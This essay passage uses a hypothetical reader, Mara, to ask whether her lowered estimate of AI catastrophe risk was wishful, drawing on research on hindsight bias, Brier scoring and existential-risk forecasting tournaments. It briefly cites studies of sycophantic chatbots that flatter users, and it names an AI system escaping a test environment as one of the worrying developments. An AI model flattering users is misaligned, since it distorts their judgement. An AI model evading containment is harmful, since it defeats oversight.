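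Evidence matters even more. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes how Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot answer those reasons. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without counter-evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a later experiment in which the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. People often want to believe conspiracy theories, so it is encouraging that specific facts could weaken their belief.

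There is more evidence about a conspiracy theory than about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, though, and a chatbot that argues well could move Mara too far. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed answers changed people's beliefs more, and that people who were unsure at first moved furthest. If Mara asked for the case against 10% and read nothing else, she might be back at 30% the same day, for no better reason than she had in April. She could ask for the strongest case on each side in separate conversations, without telling the chatbot her own view in either one.

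None of this would tell her whether she had been wishful. An agreeable chatbot will probably call her revision reasonable whatever caused it. If she tells a chatbot to accuse her of wishful thinking, it will find grounds, and it would find them for the other Mara too. In both cases the answer depends on her instructions and hardly at all on what happened in April, so its diagnostic value is close to 1. A chatbot's objections can still improve her estimate if they are sound.

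Talking to a flattering chatbot first might even make Mara's friend less useful to her. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. People who had used flattering AI found it harder to deal with other people. Mara's friend is going to ask about the February message, and Mara may not enjoy the question if she has grown used to being told she is right.

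### What to show a critic, and when

Mara should give her friend the record before her own account of it. If she begins by explaining how carefully she read the essay, her friend will hear a sincere, fluent story that would sound much the same if it were wrong. The record should include the January reasons for 30%, the messages, and a list of what she read, including the articles she closed after two paragraphs. Mara shouldn't choose which items to include, because that would be another way for her wish to influence the result.

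Better still, someone else could judge part of the record without knowing which answer would comfort her. Suppose Mara commented on ten worrying articles and ten hopeful ones over the winter and spring. Her friend could remove anything from the comments that revealed an article's conclusion, then ask a colleague to rate how demanding each comment was. The friend would then compare the ratings for the two groups. If Mara was much harder on the worrying articles, and those articles weren't worse, she had been applying different standards.

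Nobody has measured how often this test finds a clear double standard, but suppose it finds one in 60% of people whose revision was motivated and 20% of people whose revision wasn't. Finding one would then raise the probability that Mara's revision was motivated from 50% to 75%, and finding none would lower it to 33%. A wishful person couldn't easily avoid showing a double standard just by being sincere, because she wrote the comments before she knew that anyone would compare them.

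For the next essay, the friend should be involved earlier. Before reading it, Mara could agree to explain afterwards how she judged it. Her friend would read it separately without sharing an opinion, and Mara would send her notes and new estimate before they discussed it.

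## Written and scored forecasts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If Mara sends her friend a new estimate after each essay, she will build a dated record of what she believed. That may seem unnecessary, since most people expect to remember their own predictions.

### Memory for past predictions

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested such memories with students at two Israeli universities. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, the students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to repeat their original estimates or, if they had forgotten them, to work out what they would have said.

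About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they now believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. On the line the researchers fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event 20% and later believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61%. For events that hadn't happened, 57% of students remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could have been chance.

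The students therefore remembered the trips as less surprising than they had been. Someone who gave an event 30% and remembers giving it 50% will feel that he more or less expected it, and has little reason to change how he predicts. The essay *Hindsight bias* concludes that people have to write their predictions down in advance. Merely having made them doesn't seem to help. Another 64 students, who hadn't predicted anything, estimated what they would have said before the trips, and their answers were skewed in the same direction by about the same amount.

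Mara has changed her mind without learning how anything turned out, which is closer to what Wolfe and Williams studied in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). At the start of term, 128 students rated how firmly they believed or disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Two or three months later, they read an article that argued for one side, then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.

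On a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest form of their original view, students who read an article against that view began at 2.23 on average and ended at 4.02. They remembered having begun at 3.58, three-quarters of the way from their original belief to their new one. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result (2.18 at the start, 3.92 at the end and 3.48 as the remembered start). Students who understood the article better, or remembered more of it, were no better at recalling what they used to think.

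Part of this error may have nothing to do with changing one's mind. The researchers had picked only students with firm views, and some of them would have given a milder answer on another day. That could explain why students who read an article they agreed with also misremembered their earlier views, by about 0.4 points. But the error was more than three times as large among students who read the opposing article, and it was largest among those who had changed their minds most. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an old belief from whatever is in their minds now, perhaps because they assume their views rarely change.

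Mara may remember her earlier view better than these students remembered theirs, because she lost sleep over AI and few of them had thought much about spanking. But if her memory also moved three-quarters of the way toward her current view, she would recall having been at 15% in January, and a drop from 15% to 10% would hardly seem to need explaining.

### What a dated note would preserve

Mara's friend still has her messages from January, so Mara can check the number she gave and her two reasons for it. The messages don't record which objections she already knew, how good she thought they were, or what would have changed her mind. Her memory of those things may have drifted towards what she thinks in June.

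She could have written a better note in ten minutes, with her estimate, her definition of catastrophe, her reasons in order of importance, the best argument against her view, and how much she hoped to be wrong. In April she could then have checked whether the hopeful essay added anything to that argument.

With such a note, Mara would know how her view had changed, but not why. She would have one page with 30% on it and another with 10% whether her revision was wishful or fair-minded, so the two pages have a diagnostic value of exactly 1.

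The note would bear more directly on the cause if she had also predicted in it how she would respond to evidence. Suppose she had written in January that she would come down to 20% if a company's monitoring caught most of the faults planted in its systems. The essay described that result, and she came down to 10%. She divided her odds by almost four in April, although in January she thought the result would justify dividing them by only 1.7.

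Fair-minded people would sometimes overshoot too, because the essay may have contained more than the bare result and because it is hard to judge evidence before seeing it. If 45% of people with motivated revisions overshot this far, and 30% of people with unmotivated ones did, the diagnostic value would be 1.5. The probability that Mara's revision was motivated would then rise from 50% to 60%.

### The Brier score

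Mara's record becomes more useful if it includes forecasts she can soon check against what happens. Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

For example, Mara gives a 30% chance to a new AI law passing this year and an 80% chance to a company releasing its next model by Christmas. Both happen. Her penalties are (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so her Brier score is their average, 0.265. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

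The score rewards people for stating what they believe. If Mara thinks the law has a 30% chance and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she says 10% because it sounds calmer, her expected penalty is 0.25. But this incentive doesn't help if a wish has already changed her belief. If she sincerely thought the chance was 10%, she would expect a penalty of only 0.09 for saying so.

Scores over many questions do identify a skill. *Research summary prediction polling* describes a tournament in which the most accurate 2% of forecasters in the first year kept beating their peers in the second. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of people interested enough in forecasting to volunteer, and they earned their scores on questions much more clear-cut than most problems in life.

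### Errors on the comforting side

A Brier score doesn't show the direction of a person's mistakes, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes its sign. Suppose Mara lists 20 AI developments that would worry her, such as a system breaking out of a company's test environment. She gives each a 30% chance of happening within 18 months, so she expects about six of them. Eleven happen, and her Brier score is 0.31. A gloomier acquaintance gives 30% to each of 20 developments that would please him, and 11 of those happen. He also scores 0.31, although he was too pessimistic and Mara was too hopeful.

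The direction of forecasting errors tells us more about wishful thinking than their size does. Other causes of bad forecasts, such as haste and inattention, should produce errors in both directions, while a wish for relief should produce errors mostly on the comforting side. Someone with an excellent overall score can still be wishful about the few questions that frighten her.

Bad luck could explain some of the surplus in Mara's case. If 30% was the right figure for every event, and the events were independent, the probability that exactly k of them happen is:

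P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from 20. Adding up the results for k from 11 to 20 gives 1.7%. That is how often a calibrated forecaster, one whose 30% events happen 30% of the time, would see 11 or more of the 20 events happen.

But AI developments aren't independent, because one technical advance or one lax regulator can make many of them more likely at once. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly over the 18 months, and each event has a 45% chance if progress is quick and a 15% chance if it is slow. Mara's 30% is still right on average, but the probability of 11 or more events rises from 2% to about 12%. If a single cause decided everything, there would be a 30% chance that all 20 events happen and a 70% chance that none do. Twenty related forecasts can therefore amount to far fewer than 20 separate tests.

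Even if Mara could rule out bad luck, she might have expected too few of the worrying events only because she didn't realise how fast AI was improving. She could check this by also forecasting welcome developments that depend on rapid progress, such as an AI system finding a new antibiotic. If she underestimated both kinds, she probably misjudged the speed of AI progress. If she underestimated only the worrying kind, wishful thinking would be a better explanation.

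It wouldn't be the only one, because a calm reader who trusted the hopeful essay would also expect few accidents and many successes. The forecasts would also date from after June. If they leaned toward comforting outcomes, that would suggest that Mara is too hopeful now, but it would be only indirect evidence that she was wishful when she read the essay in April.

### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts of this kind can be scored within a few years, but Mara's 10% is about the rest of the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people made both short-run and long-run forecasts, so the results offer some evidence on whether a good short-run record supports a long-run estimate.

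The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute offered rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

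Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why ordinary tournaments work poorly for this subject. Feedback comes too slowly, and nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for every question about the years after 2030, rewarding participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

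People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%. Hadshar thinks this could justify giving more weight to low estimates if reciprocal scores also track accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows yet whether they do. She also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting each other, and that they are a fairly small social circle. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't reveal a wish that a whole group shared, because someone with the same wish would be good at predicting the group's forecasts.

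### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had improved much faster than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
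|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025. On that one question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier penalty of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, and a forecast of 8.6% has a penalty of 0.84.

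The superforecasters' probabilities for the four results multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of seeing all four only if the results were independent. General improvements in language models contributed to all of them, so the participants' errors were closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

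These errors may not have been wishful, although they would all comfort someone who fears both AI and climate change, because participants expected dangerous technology to come slowly and helpful technology to come quickly. People who put extinction by AI at 0.38% didn't obviously need comfort about it, and many people are pleased when a computer gets better at mathematics. The experts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters about AI and further from it about climate technology, which is what we would see if they expected all technology to move faster than the superforecasters did.

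One participant's account also suggests ignorance as an explanation. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. He hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, and he thought the discussions had to cover too many questions. A reasonable person who remembered 75 years of exaggerated claims about AI might have made the same mistake without any wishful thinking.

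### Whether a good score supports a risk estimate

The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

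This result is weaker than it may sound, because scores based on at most 38 questions measure skill only roughly. The most and least accurate types of participant differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could have been chance. Superforecasters and experts were almost level, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

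Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so Mara has reason to consult several people's estimates instead of looking for one person with an outstanding record. But the median estimate for extinction, 0.38%, is as untested as the individual estimates.

More of the questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will be some evidence of who better understood the pace of AI, but a person could be right about the pace and wrong about the danger.

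As Alexander notes, even humanity's survival until 2100 would be little evidence about which group's estimate of extinction risk was more accurate. Someone who considered 3% and 0.4% equally credible beforehand would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one.

Suppose Mara forecasts 50 AI developments over the next two years and gets an excellent score. Her friend would have good reason to trust her next forecast of a benchmark or a product launch, but not much more reason than before to trust her 10% estimate of the chance of extinction. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores mostly takes knowledge of trends, whereas estimating the chance of extinction requires judging how systems that don't yet exist will behave and whether people will be able to control them.

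An excellent score wouldn't rule out wishful thinking either. People deceive themselves least when they will soon find out whether they were right, as they would with any question that can be scored within two years. Mara could answer all 50 questions honestly and still believe what she wants to about 2100. If 85% of people with a motivated risk estimate would do well on the short-run questions, and 90% of people with an unmotivated one, then doing well would lower the probability that Mara's estimate was motivated from 50% to about 49%.

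A bad record could be more informative, at least if the errors were mostly in the same direction. Someone who is wishful even about questions that will soon be settled is likely to be wishful about the rest.

### More recent forecasts of AI

Other scored forecasts help separate wishful thinking from ignorance, because people who are merely ignorant should improve once they see their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Scores on tests such as MATH were far higher than experts and superforecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

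Wishful thinking could explain why the superforecasters didn't adjust their forecasts, but so could a general rule that the world changes slowly, which had served them well in politics and economics. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration relied on such a rule.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that survey participants were, in aggregate, about right on benchmarks. They underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found one clear exception among the benchmarks, which was Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

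The forecasters' written explanations point to reasons other than wishful thinking for their errors about AI hacking, though wishful thinking might be expected here because hacking is one of the less welcome things an AI system can learn. Some reasoned that the benchmark was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because those would bring unwelcome attention. That was a mistake about what companies would publish, and readers couldn't have seen it if the forecasters had recorded only their numbers.

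The institute now runs a panel that could eventually provide much better evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, which will continue for three years according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In the eighth round, published in June 2026, panellists were asked for the first time to revisit a question from the opening round, about how AI will have affected society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* can therefore compare their new answers with those they gave in the summer of 2025, without relying on memory.

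There is already early evidence on one of the panel's forecasts, which concerned ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. In a report published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which criticises how the institute summarised its findings. By July, the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The forecast was for AI to beat the superforecasters, not match them, so it may still prove right, but progress again looks faster than the median forecaster expected.

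Superforecasters had nevertheless predicted an earlier date than the other groups. Few of them probably wanted a machine to match the skill they are known for. The group with the most obvious reason to hope for slow progress on this question therefore expected the fastest progress, which counts against the idea that wishful thinking explains their caution about AI in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute also hopes to learn what its most accurate panellists believe about other topics, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If people who forecast AI well year after year shared a view of the long-run danger, Mara would have more reason to take that view seriously than the 2025 scoring gave her. They could still all have the same blind spot about questions no one can score.

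Forecasts can also be reliable in general but biased on the subjects that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically off in some highly consequential areas. Averaging scores across all areas would obscure such a bias.

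### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

Taking part in a tournament might change how Mara thinks, even if she learns little from her score. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes proposed that people become less extreme when they have to turn their political opinions into probabilities and then see how they did. The abstract of their paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), compares forecasting with other exercises that make people humbler about what they know, such as exploring another point of view or explaining exactly how a policy would work.

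The paper, published in the journal *Cognition* in 2019, compared people who forecast American domestic events in a two-year tournament to people who didn't forecast. A summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that the forecasters held more moderate political views and attributed more moderate views to the other side.

Whether forecasting caused the moderation depends on how people became forecasters, since open-minded people may be more willing to spend two years having their opinions scored. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for months, and their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI still differed by about a factor of ten, which is a reason not to expect too much from forecasting.

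A moderate view can also be wrong or wishful. On some questions the extreme answer is right. If Mara became more moderate, she might move from 10% towards what she saw as the middle of the debate, which would be an improvement only if the middle was closer to the truth.

How people update may reveal more than how moderate they are. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023) describes research by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, who found that the most accurate forecasters tend to revise often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tend to keep their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. Mara's single drop of 20 points looks like one of these large revisions. The drop doesn't reveal her motive, though, and a large revision is the right response to major news.

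In his own experiment, Chen randomly assigned participants to see forecasts and arguments that were either similar to one another or diverse, then let them revise their own forecasts. Seeing diverse views had no detectable effect on accuracy, and people who saw them revised less often. These results give little support to the idea that a tournament improves people's forecasts simply by showing them different opinions.

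### A record as something to defend

A public record might also do harm. Once Mara has told everyone 10%, she may defend the number instead of reconsidering it, as people often do after committing to an opinion.

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, lists two common ways forecasters do this when an expected event fails to happen. They can insist that it almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Vague language also makes this easier, because "this might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance.

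Exact wording, a number and a date make these defences harder to use, so the objection applies less to a scored forecast than to an ordinary public opinion. A person who wants a good score also has a reason to revise her forecast as soon as the evidence changes. But nobody will ever score Mara's estimate for 2100, so this incentive would not counter her wish to seem consistent on the question where she most needs to stay flexible.

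The effect of Mara's wish to seem consistent depends on when she makes her forecast public. If she had published her 30% in January, that wish would have kept her near 30% in April, despite her wish for relief. If her public record begins in June at 10%, both wishes would give her reasons to stay there. Her friend should therefore give more weight to a comforting revision that someone made despite having publicly committed to a higher number.

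Alexander made such a revision in his article on the tournament. He had publicly put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. After reading the much lower forecasts, which he called great news in one sense, he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He said he felt some pressure to move because so many careful people disagreed with him, but the arguments McCluskey had reported seemed too weak to move him further.

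His public commitment evidently didn't stop him from changing his mind, though it may have made the change smaller. Readers can check that the forecasts were as low as he said, and can judge how far a person should defer to them. But they can't tell from the article whether the good news relieved him, or whether that relief accounted for a few points of the change.

Mara can avoid most of the pressure by keeping her record private. She could seal each dated note, give her friend a sealed copy, and write each new estimate before looking at the last one. She would then have no audience to be consistent for, and she could later check her memory against her friend's copy.
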